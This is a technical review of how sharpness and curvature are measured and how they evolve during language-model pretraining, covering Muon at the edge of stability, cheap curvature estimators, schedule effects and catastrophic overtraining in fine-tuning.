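Some developers now train most of a language model's weight matrices with Muon, an optimizer that changes the gradient more drastically than Adam does. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions. Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but singular values all close to 1. For example, a diagonal gradient matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes an update with both entries close to 1.

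When gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic has $\eta\lambda=2$, the curvature is at its stability limit, each step leaves the loss unchanged, and each step exactly reverses the one before. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that these three conditions do not occur together in language models trained with Muon. They tested models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights, mostly using a version of Muon without momentum.

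The curvature limit also held for Muon, where the counterpart of sharpness is the largest curvature over all update matrices with singular values of at most 1, divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values. In the 130-million-weight runs, this generalized sharpness approached $2/\eta$ while the learning rate was constant, at all four peak learning rates from 0.02 to 0.12.

The curvature along the actual updates was much lower, but it also stayed near its balance point, the value at which a step leaves the loss unchanged. The same was true of the 1-billion-weight runs at three batch sizes. This is limited evidence of an edge, because any run that improves only slowly has to be near the balance point. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the curvature along the updates cannot stay a fixed distance below that point at a constant learning rate, because the loss would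 then fall without bound.

Successive updates did not reverse direction. In the 130-million-weight runs, the median cosine between them was between −0.05 and −0.03, which means they were nearly perpendicular; an exact reversal would give −1. In the one run with a momentum of 0.95, which is closer to how developers use Muon, the median was +0.71, and the loss balance remained.

The most useful experiment changed the learning rate in the middle of a 130-million-weight run. Halving the rate doubles the balance point, which left the curvature along the updates 50% below it. Doubling the rate left the curvature 88% above it. A thousand steps later, the curvature had adapted to the new rate in both cases, and the gaps were down to 9% and 0.3%. The model with the doubled rate also had the lower validation loss after the final decay, although its steps had at first raised the loss. With Muon too,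 a learning rate that is too high for the current curvature can be a good choice.

### How far ahead a local quadratic predicts the loss

The quadratic approximation can predict the loss surprisingly well late in training, given that being at the edge means it almost fails. Meterez and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 10% of a run and trained three continuations from each: one on the real loss, one on the loss with the network replaced by its linear approximation, and one on the full quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix. They evaluated the resulting weights in the real model. The table shows how long each approximation predicted the drop in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole run. The maximum is 10 because each continuation lasted 10% of the run.

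| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear network | 0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear network | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linear network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10 |

Early in training, both approximations become inaccurate almost immediately, so the network must be changing too much for a linear approximation to stay accurate. From the middle of training on, the linearized network usually stays accurate for longer than the quadratic approximation. The linearized network keeps the exact cross-entropy loss, whose curvature changes with the model's predictions, while the quadratic approximation holds that curvature fixed.

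These runs used a cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The schedule probably explains part of the approximations' accuracy late in training, because a low learning rate keeps the weights closer to the checkpoint and moves the run away from the edge of stability. With a constant learning rate, the approximations matched the real loss very poorly, and Meterez and colleagues suspect the edge of stability is the reason. A fixed quadratic leaves out the changes in curvature that keep training stable there.

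The quadratic's failure early in training is the bigger problem for comparing saved checkpoints. If the percentages for the 1,024-sequence runs also held for Pythia, a quadratic computed at 10% of training would be accurate for about 430 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, less than half the distance to the next checkpoint. One computed at 90% would be accurate to the end of the run.

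## Can curvature be tracked without computing the Hessian?

Curvature can be tracked without computing the Hessian, but the result depends on the direction in which it is measured. Computing the loss at a few slightly shifted settings of the weights is enough to estimate the curvature along one direction. This requires only forward passes, with no gradients, and researchers have done it for language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Curvature along the optimizer's update usually rises and falls with sharpness, but it can be several times lower. Curvature along random directions is closer to the average.

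### Critical sharpness

The measure that Kalra and colleagues use starts from the optimizer's update direction $\Delta\theta$, so that a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\Delta\theta$. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest one at which this single step raises the loss, and critical sharpness is 2 divided by it:

$$\eta_c=\inf\{\eta>0 : L(\theta-\eta\Delta\theta)>L(\theta)\},\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

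The 2 makes critical sharpness equal to the curvature $\lambda$ for gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, where the limit is $2/\lambda$.

A line search finds $\eta_c$. It tries a first guess and doubles it until the loss exceeds its current value, or halves it until the loss no longer does. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. Suppose that the true value is 0.1835 and the first guess is 0.1:

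| Forward pass | Learning rate tried | Loss compared with the start | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Lower | Above 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Higher | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | Lower | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.175 | Lower | 0.175 to 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1875 | Higher | 0.175 to 0.1875 |
| 6 | 0.18125 | Lower | 0.18125 to 0.1875 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.1844, which gives a critical sharpness of 10.85 instead of 10.9. Four midpoint tests always reduce the error to about 3% or less. Each new measurement starts from the previous estimate, so finding the interval usually takes one or two trials, which brings the total to five or six forward passes. The first measurement can take more if the initial guess is poor.

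A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a gradient, so a line search with six forward passes takes as much as two gradients. A hundred Hessian-vector products on the same text would take the same compute as 900 forward passes. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reduces this to fewer than five products by starting power iteration from the previous eigenvector, but these still take the compute of up to 36 forward passes, and the method relies on a clear gap between the top two eigenvalues. The line search also works with fused attention kernels because it needs no second derivatives.

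### An average of eigenvalues

The quadratic approximation shows what the line search measures. Along the update, it gives

$$L(\theta-\eta\Delta\theta)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,\Delta\theta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\eta^2\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta .$$

The loss is back at its starting value when the last two terms cancel, which happens at $\eta=2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ with

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^{\top}g}.$$

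This is the directional sharpness. It equals critical sharpness as long as the quadratic approximation holds out to $\eta_c$.

In plain gradient descent, the update direction is the gradient itself. Write it as a combination of the Hessian's eigenvectors, $g=\sum_i c_iu_i$. Multiplying by $H$ multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, so

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{g^{\top}g}=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

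Directional sharpness is therefore an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along each eigenvector. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient lies entirely along the corresponding eigenvectors. For an optimizer that rescales the gradient but has no momentum, the same formula holds with the preconditioned Hessian and the correspondingly rescaled gradient. The formula is only approximate for Adam, because Adam uses momentum.

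Take eigenvalues of 100 and 1, with gradient components of 1 and 3 along their eigenvectors. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{1^2\cdot100+3^2\cdot1}{1^2+3^2}=10.9,\qquad \eta_c=\frac{2}{10.9}\approx0.18 .$$

The true sharpness is 100, so repeated gradient descent is stable only below a learning rate of 0.02. A single step at nine times that rate still doesn't raise the loss, because the progress along the flat direction makes up for the overshoot along the steep one.

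That can happen only once. The toy loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$ has gradient $(1,\ 3)$ at $x=0.01$, $y=3$. A step with $\eta=0.18$ leads to $x=-0.17$, $y=2.46$ and lowers the loss slightly, from 4.51 to 4.47. But the gradient there is $(-17,\ 2.46)$, which lies almost entirely along the steep direction. Directional sharpness is now 98 and the critical learning rate is 0.02, even though only the gradient has changed and the Hessian is the same.

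### Agreement with true sharpness

Kalra and colleagues saw a similar jump in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs. With gradient descent on the full training set, true sharpness rose from the start, while critical and directional sharpness stayed nearly constant and then climbed abruptly to $2/\eta$. The toy example suggests that this happens because little of the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature before the oscillations begin, so a measurement along the gradient barely changes as the true sharpness rises. Once the weights start to oscillate, that direction dominates the gradient.

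With smaller batches, all three measures rose gradually from the beginning. Once training reached the edge of stability, true sharpness tended to oscillate above $2/\eta$, while the two directional measures stayed closer to that value.

The comparison on language models used a GPT-style transformer with about 100 million weights, trained with Adam and a warmup-stable-decay schedule at three learning rates. Critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness through all three stages of the schedule. This is the main evidence that the measure works for language models, but it supports using critical sharpness to follow trends, not to estimate the eigenvalue, because the values stayed below the theoretical limit for preconditioned sharpness.

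*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (R and Frochte, 2026) tested a cruder version more thoroughly on image classifiers. Its search starts from a step size of 1 and halves it until the loss falls by at least a tiny fraction of what the slope predicts. This resembles the first half of the search for critical sharpness, and it determines the curvature along the step only to within a factor of two. The curvature along the gradient was typically about 0.6 times the true sharpness.

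In runs trained with Adam, AdamW or SGD, the correlation between the logarithms of the step size and the sharpness was between −0.54 and −0.86 (negative because high curvature means a small step). With each run's linear trend removed, it was between −0.36 and −0.73. So the step size does carry information about shorter-term changes in sharpness, but a good part of a strong raw correlation can come from both quantities drifting over training.

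The agreement also depends on the optimizer. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small image classifier on full batches with 13 optimizers at five learning rates each, and compared sharpness with its theoretical limit. For gradient descent, the typical ratio of sharpness to this limit rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, it reached 21, although the curvature along AdaGrad's steps was almost exactly at the balance point where a step leaves the loss unchanged. For Adam, sharpness was about 0.96 of its limit, and the curvature along the steps was also about 0.96 of the balance point. Lee and Lee attribute this match to two deviations that cancel, since Adam's update did not lie entirely along the top eigenvector either.

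### Including the optimizer's state

Momentum changes the threshold for a directional measurement. According to Kim and Lee's *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (ICML 2026), the threshold at which a step stops lowering the loss stays at $2/\eta$ for every optimizer, provided the update direction includes the optimizer's state, such as Adam's running averages.

The equations for Adam's stability limit show how this works. At the limit, with $\beta_1=0.9$, the running average shrinks the gradient along the top eigenvector from $\lambda x$ to $\lambda x/19$. The curvature along the update is then

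$$\frac{\lambda\,(\lambda x/19)^2}{(\lambda x/19)\,\lambda x}=\frac{\lambda}{19}.$$

Without weight decay, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is $\lambda=38/\eta$, so the directional value is exactly $2/\eta$. This probably explains much of the gap in the GPT-style runs. Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness with $38/\eta$ and attributed the gap to averaging over eigenvectors, but momentum alone can account for a factor of 19.

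Ignoring the optimizer's state can produce large errors. R and Frochte adapted their search to Adam by stepping along roughly the sign of the current mini-batch gradient, without Adam's running averages. On GPT-2, readings taken during training gave step sizes about 50 times smaller than the learning rates that were safe in practice. A sign step moves every weight by the full amount, even when that weight's gradient is mostly noise, whereas Adam's averaging would cancel much of the noise.

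Kim and Lee propose two estimators that need only one or two extra forward passes per training step. One is a symmetric finite difference. In its standard form, it compares the loss a small distance $\varepsilon$ ahead of and behind the current weights:

$$\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta\approx\frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon\Delta\theta)+L(\theta-\varepsilon\Delta\theta)-2L(\theta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

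The slope cancels because it raises the loss on one side as much as it lowers the loss on the other. The other estimator uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change after a small step. For a model trained with cross-entropy, the divergence is approximately half the squared step length times the curvature of the Gauss-Newton matrix along the step, so this estimator cannot detect negative curvature.

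In full-batch CIFAR-10 training with gradient descent and AdamW, both estimators reproduced progressive sharpening and then oscillated around $2/\eta$. The KL version needed less compute and followed the reference curvature more cleanly. Neither has been tested with the noisy mini-batches of language-model pretraining.

Any finite-difference estimate also depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on language models, estimated the curvature along one chosen direction from differences between gradients. Changing the step size reduced the estimate from 0.0032 to 0.0016, but the curvature was still about four to seven times that along random directions. Comparisons made with the same step size are therefore more reliable than absolute values.

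Lee and Lee avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ by using the training step itself. If a step changes the loss by $\Delta L$, the average curvature along it is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\left(1+\frac{\Delta L}{\eta\,g^{\top}\Delta\theta}\right).$$

In full-batch training this takes only a dot product, because training already computes both losses. For a network with 777,000 weights, it took 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 110 for an eight-step Lanczos estimate of sharpness. With mini-batches, however, the losses before and after a step are normally computed on different text, so a comparable $\Delta L$ requires another forward pass.

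### What the update direction hides

A measurement along the update cannot detect steep directions in which the update doesn't move. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows with a simple quadratic that directions with almost no gradient can dominate the preconditioned sharpness, as the weights of rare words and nearly dead neurons can in language models. Such directions have little effect on curvature along the update until they receive a gradient again. This is useful for predicting whether the next step will raise the loss, but it also means that a low critical sharpness doesn't rule out a large eigenvalue.

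As with the curvature along Muon's updates, a value near $2/\eta$ is also less informative than it looks, because part of any agreement with the learning rate follows from arithmetic. In Lee and Lee's formula, $\eta\,g^{\top}\Delta\theta$ is the drop in loss that the slope alone predicts. If the actual drop is only a tenth of that, the curvature along the step must be 90% of $2/\eta$. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves a general version of this result for gradient descent.

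With momentum, the update can point uphill on the current mini-batch, so that even the smallest step raises the loss. The critical learning rate is then zero and critical sharpness is infinite, however small the curvature. Strong negative curvature along the update can instead make the critical learning rate large and critical sharpness small, because the loss may not rise until the step is far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

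Curvature is harder to measure from saved checkpoints than during training because the update direction is missing. After rebuilding Adam's averages for OLMo 2 7B, Kalra and colleagues kept the weights frozen and averaged the critical learning rate over 100 steps, using about 65,000 tokens per step, a sixtieth of the original batch. The noisier gradients raise Adam's estimate of their squared size, which shortens the update. Freezing the weights also means that a gradient that would flip sign at every step of real training keeps its sign, so momentum no longer suppresses it. These biases act in different directions and may change during a run. The trend across checkpoints is still useful, but the values aren't directly comparable with $2/\eta$ for the original run.

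### Random perturbations

Random noise in the weights gives a measure of curvature without an update direction. Suppose that every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The slope terms average out to zero, and the quadratic approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i\lambda_i .$$

The result depends on the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the average curvature times the number of weights. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the trace with second derivatives, averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over random vectors $v$.

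*MONA* (2026), which introduces an optimizer, reports "sharpness" as the rise in loss after a step of length 0.001 up the gradient. For a model with 6 billion weights, the rise was 0.000517 at the start of training. A gradient of length 0.52 would produce that rise with no curvature, so this measure probably reflects mostly the slope.

The largest models tested with random noise are in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion. They add noise with $\sigma=10^{-5}$ to every weight and compute the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original and noisy models. They use a 4,000-example sample of the Pile, Pythia's training text, and average over ten draws of noise per batch. To second order, the expected divergence is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues. It has no first-order term because the divergence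 is at its minimum, zero, when there is no noise.

Ten draws are probably enough. For a simplified spectrum of three million eigenvalues, with $\lambda_i=1/i$, a single draw varies by about 12% and the average of ten varies by about 4%.

If the noise scale $\sigma$ is too large, the perturbed model leaves the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so $\sigma=10^{-5}$ gives a length of about 0.04 for Pythia-14m but 0.9 for a model with 8 billion weights. If $\sigma$ is too small, the noise can be lost to rounding. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are $6\times10^{-5}$ apart, so adding noise of size $10^{-5}$ to a weight stored in that format would usually leave it unchanged. The perturbed weights therefore have to be in 32-bit precision. Doubling $\sigma$ is a way to check the choice, since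 the divergence should roughly quadruple.

To validate the measure, Rofin and colleagues computed the true largest eigenvalue for the pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-14m and found that the two curves matched closely. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one very small model, and R and Frochte's results show how much a shared trend can contribute to such agreement. The two quantities also don't have to move together mathematically, since doubling the largest eigenvalue can raise the sum by only a few percent.

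One of their own experiments shows the difficulty. They resumed pretraining SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, for 2,000 steps and lowered the learning rate to zero over the second half. They expected the measure to rise, but it fell slightly, as it did in a run with a constant learning rate. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text interfered. It is also possible that the largest eigenvalue rose while the sum did not, which a few dozen Hessian-vector products on the same checkpoints could have tested.

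Shivagunde and colleagues perturb the weights in a similar way but measure the loss itself. They draw 100 random directions, move the weights forward and backward by several distances along each, and average the changes in loss on 1,000 held-out examples. Moving equally far in both directions cancels the effect of the slope. Because the average combines several distances, it describes the shape of the loss across a whole neighborhood, not just the curvature at its center. It also includes negative curvature, which the KL measure leaves out.

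Their sharpness ranking of pretraining methods depended on the direction in which they moved the weights. They compared ordinary pretraining with methods that save memory by restricting weights or updates to low-rank matrices. Along random directions, the ordinary models were in sharper basins than the low-rank ones. Along the top singular direction of each weight matrix, which is the direction the matrix amplifies most, the ranking was mostly reversed. The second comparison reflects step size as well as curvature, because they scaled each move by the matrix's largest singular value, which ranged from about 3 to 40 between methods.

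They also report how much the rise in loss varies between directions. This variance depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, so it gives large eigenvalues more weight than the average does. With $\lambda_i=1/i$, the top ten eigenvalues contribute 19% of the sum but 94% of the sum of squares. Consistent with this, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) found that probing only the top eigenvectors in a transformer reproduced the mean-squared signal from the full weight space almost exactly. Their paper, *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, is a small study of how the loss landscape settles as the data grows.

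These noise measures all depend on how the weights are scaled. In some networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the effect of a fixed amount of noise. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore adapts its curvature measures to the size of the weights. Without this correction, weight growth during pretraining can look like a change in curvature.

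### The methods compared

The passes in the table do not include the computation of an update direction, which a saved checkpoint also needs.

| Method | Quantity measured | Passes needed | Second derivatives | Largest model | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration or Lanczos | Largest eigenvalue | About 100 Hessian-vector products; fewer than 5 when tracking | Yes, unless estimated from gradients | 120 billion weights, with only 10 steps | Compute, and clustered eigenvalues |
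| Critical sharpness (Kalra and colleagues) | Curvature along the update | 5 to 6 forward | No | 7 billion | Misses steep directions outside the update |
| Halving search (R and Frochte) | Curvature along the gradient, within a factor of two | About 5 forward | No | GPT-2 | Too coarse for small changes |
| Finite difference or KL along the update (Kim and Lee) | Curvature along the update | 1 to 2 forward | No | CIFAR-10 networks | Untested with mini-batches |
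| Loss change of one step (Lee and Lee) | Average curvature along the step | None extra on full batches | No | 777,000 | Hard to interpret with mini-batches |
| Gaussian noise and KL (Rofin and colleagues) | Sum of Gauss-Newton eigenvalues | 10 noisy forward passes and 1 without noise per batch | No | 8 billion | Can miss a change in the largest eigenvalue |
| Random directions (Shivagunde and colleagues) | Average rise in loss over several distances | 200 forward per distance | No | 350 million | Depends on the scale of the weights |

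## How does sharpness change over warmup, steady training and decay, and what follows for fine-tuning?

Sharpness falls early in a language model's training, stays roughly level while the learning rate is constant, and rises when the learning rate falls. Much of this pattern follows from the learning-rate schedule, because sharpness tends to settle near a limit set by the learning rate. The late rise still matters for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. A model usually loses more of its general ability in fine-tuning if its learning rate has already decayed. Sharpness is a much better guide to this loss of ability than to how good the model is before fine-tuning.

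### The early fall

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, tracked the top Hessian eigenvalues of models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness was extremely low at the random starting weights, shot up after the first update, and then fell steeply.

Warmup lasted only 16 steps in these runs. Near its end, the loss stalled at every peak learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.008, and higher rates produced higher spikes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that warmup must keep the learning rate low until sharpness falls. When they varied the warmup length, the best length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate up to 0.004, where it reached 1,024 steps, and was the same at 0.008.

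An older explanation is that warmup itself reduces sharpness. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues gave it in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, where they trained image classifiers and small translation models. If the learning rate is slightly above the stability limit, the weights oscillate until they reach a flatter region where that learning rate is stable. Each small increase in the learning rate repeats this process, while one large increase can make training diverge.

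An image classifier trained by Gilmer and colleagues diverged within three steps at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, but trained without trouble when they added a linear warmup over 1,000 steps. The limit $2/\eta$ fell from 200 at step 100 to 20 at step 1,000, and sharpness fell over the same period. In several other networks, sharpness stayed close to $2/\eta$ for much of warmup, even when they changed the length of the warmup, which is good evidence that the rising learning rate pushes sharpness down.

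The runs by Zhou and colleagues don't show which of the two explanations is right. The learning rate had peaked by step 16, so it could have caused the later fall in sharpness. A run at a very low learning rate would be a cleaner test, because instability could not cause a fall there. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, sharpness dipped only briefly before rising.

Zhou and colleagues also measured plain sharpness, although Adam's stability depends on preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues measured preconditioned sharpness in their GPT-style models, and it too fell during warmup.

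### The plateau and the late rise

The GPT-style runs were short, about 10,000 steps of a million tokens each. During the stable stage, preconditioned sharpness stayed at the stability limit for all three learning rates, then rose again when the learning rate decayed.

Two much larger models followed the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues applied their noise measure, the change in a model's predictions after small random changes to its weights, to the public checkpoints of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Both models were trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The measure was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The long flat stretch rules out a steady rise with the amount of text. The timing alone doesn't prove that the decay caused the rise, since developers often change the data mix at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say they cannot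 claim causality, and they failed to reproduce the rise when they resumed the SmolLM3 run.

For OLMo 2 7B, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness fell rapidly at first and then rose through the rest of the main stage (4 trillion tokens) and all of mid-training (50 billion). They present this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at such a scale. The rise is less surprising given the learning rate schedule, because the stability limit rises as the learning rate falls, and a model that stayed near that limit would show the same curve. The cosine schedule was meant to reach a tenth of the peak learning rate at 5 trillion tokens, but AI2 stopped it at 4 trillion, when the rate was still about 19% of the peak. The limit therefore rose about 5.4-fold during the main stage. In mid-training, the learning rate fell to zero, so the limit grew without bound.

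The levels of the two OLMo 2 curves are not directly comparable either, because Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness on web text for the main stage and on the mid-training mix for mid-training.

Curvature along random directions follows a similar pattern but with different timing. In models with 60 to 350 million weights, Shivagunde and colleagues found that the loss surface around successive checkpoints was sharp at first, then flattened, then sharpened again. At the largest size, most training methods reached their flattest point between steps 12,000 and 18,000 of 60,000. With CoLA, a low-rank method, curvature at that size rose from step 6,000 to the end, with no flat period. These results come from single runs, so the exact timing could be partly due to chance.

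### The river valley

A popular account of decay, proposed by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues in 2024 to explain why warmup-stable-decay schedules work, compares the loss landscape to a valley with a river at the bottom. The valley walls are directions of high curvature, and the river follows a direction of low curvature along which the loss gently decreases. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river, but gradient noise keeps pushing them up the walls. When the learning rate falls, the weights settle to the bottom and the loss drops.

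A one-dimensional cross-section gives the size of the drop. Let $\lambda$ be the curvature across the valley and $s^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. Each step multiplies the distance from the river by $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2s^2$. Once the two effects balance, the average extra loss from bouncing is

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=100$ and $s=10$, the extra loss is 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.026 at 0.001. Cutting the learning rate tenfold slows progress along the river by the same factor but removes almost all of the extra loss.

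The account predicts that the loss of a stable-stage checkpoint understates the progress training has made, and that a short decay is enough to reveal it. It also predicts that decaying too early wastes time, because the weights then move slowly along the river.

A valley with the same width everywhere would not explain the rise in sharpness, since its Hessian never changes. The valley has to narrow in places. Bouncing between the walls then pushes the weights away from narrow stretches, just as oscillations at the edge of stability push them toward lower sharpness. For a small learning rate, the weights drift along the river as if the loss were

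$$L+\frac{\eta s^2}{4}\ln\lambda .$$

Lowering $\eta$ weakens the penalty on curvature, so the weights can move into narrower and deeper parts of the valley.

Zhou and colleagues derive a version for many directions. In their theory, training favors the basin with the lowest value of $L+\frac{\tau}{2}\ln\det H$, where $\ln\det H$ is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues and the noise scale $\tau$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin is 0.1 nats deeper than another but has twice the curvature in 1,000 directions. The deeper basin's penalty is then larger by $347\tau$. This difference is 0.35 nats at $\tau=0.001$, so training favors the flatter basin, but only 0.035 nats at $\tau=0.0001$, so training favors the deeper one.

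The theory assumes an infinitesimal learning rate, positive curvature everywhere, and enough time to reach equilibrium. Pretraining meets none of these conditions exactly, but one of the theory's predictions was still largely accurate. Three changes gave nearly identical loss curves: dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a different curve.

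### What the schedule does not explain

The simplest way to remove the schedule's effect from a sharpness curve is to multiply each value by the learning rate at that step. If a model trained with Adam at the usual momentum setting is at the edge of stability, its preconditioned sharpness times the learning rate should stay near 38. A change in this product gives information that the learning rate alone does not. The change may still come from another setting, such as the batch size, or from the schedule's speed, because curvature takes time to adjust when the learning rate falls quickly.

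Zhou and colleagues trained models with 170 million weights for 20,480 steps each at the same constant learning rate, with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Along a random direction, small batches gave wider loss basins and large batches gave deeper ones. But the run with the largest batches used about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest only 10 billion, so the extra text could explain part of the difference.

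The finding that a smaller learning rate and a larger batch are interchangeable applies to the loss, but the two might affect sharpness differently. If batches are already large, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raises the stability limit sixteenfold, while increasing the batch size hardly moves it. Measuring sharpness after each change would show whether it rises late in training because the noise falls or because the stability limit rises.

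A change in the middle of the stable stage would be better evidence that a curve contains information beyond the training schedule. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a candidate. It scores how strongly continued training amplifies a tiny change in the weights and optimizer state, and finds that high scores cluster in particular windows of training. At one sensitive checkpoint, a change of size $10^{-5}$ in the weights altered 35.7% of the model's top predictions after 200 more steps, although the validation loss stayed close to that of the unchanged run. If such windows also appear while the learning rate and batch size are constant, the schedule cannot be their direct cause.

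### Rescaling the weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017: the same function can have almost any sharpness, depending on how its weights are scaled. Take again the two-weight model with output $ab$ and loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The weights $a=b=1$ and the weights $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give the same output and zero loss, but very different curvature:

| Weights | Plain sharpness | Preconditioned sharpness | Sharpness after scaling by weight size |
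|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | 100.01 | 10.1 | 2 |

The preconditioned values assume that Adam's factors are proportional to the typical gradients, which are proportional to $b$ for the weight $a$ and to $a$ for the weight $b$. Adam's rescaling reduces the discrepancy from fiftyfold to fivefold. The last column gives an adaptive measure, which multiplies each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the matching weight before taking the largest eigenvalue. This measure is the same for both settings.

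Transformers allow the same trick. In attention, multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged.

Normalization layers, which bring the signals inside a network to a standard size, add another effect. If a group of weights feeds only into such a layer, multiplying the whole group by $c$ changes nothing, so $L(c\theta)=L(\theta)$. Differentiating twice gives

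$$H(c\theta)=\frac{1}{c^2}H(\theta).$$

Doubling these weights cuts their curvature to a quarter. Weight growth could therefore cause part of an early fall in sharpness, and a 10% shrinkage late in training would raise the curvature by 23%. In layers that multiply each other's effects, growth can instead raise curvature, as it does in the model with output $ab$. Plotting the size of each layer's weights alongside sharpness would help separate these effects.

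The objection matters less when sharpness is used to predict whether a step is stable. Scaling also affects gradient descent, whose largest stable step is fifty times smaller at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, so unadjusted sharpness is the right quantity for that prediction. It is unreliable for judging whether one checkpoint has learned a more robust function than another.

Most published checkpoint series do not adjust for weight growth. Rofin and colleagues add noise of the same size to every weight at every checkpoint. Shivagunde and colleagues also use unscaled random directions and leave open which normalization would be fairest. Fixed-size noise is still useful in practice if later changes to the model also have a fixed size, as they roughly do when fine-tuning uses Adam at a set learning rate for a set number of steps.

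### Catastrophic overtraining

Training a model on more text can make it worse after fine-tuning, even if the model keeps improving before fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several reasoning and knowledge tests. It did no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

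The quadratic approximation suggests how this happens. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$ and the pretraining gradient is small, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along $\Delta$. Longer pretraining lowers the starting loss by less and less, while $\kappa$ keeps growing. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect:

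| Checkpoint | Loss before | Rise from fine-tuning | Loss after | Loss after a change half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.60 | 0.05 | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Middle | 3.50 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 3.53 |
| Late | 3.45 | 0.20 | 3.65 | 3.50 |

With the larger change, the middle checkpoint is the best starting point. Halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter, which makes the late checkpoint best again. Springer and colleagues observed this dependence in small models, where larger perturbations and higher fine-tuning learning rates brought the turning point earlier.

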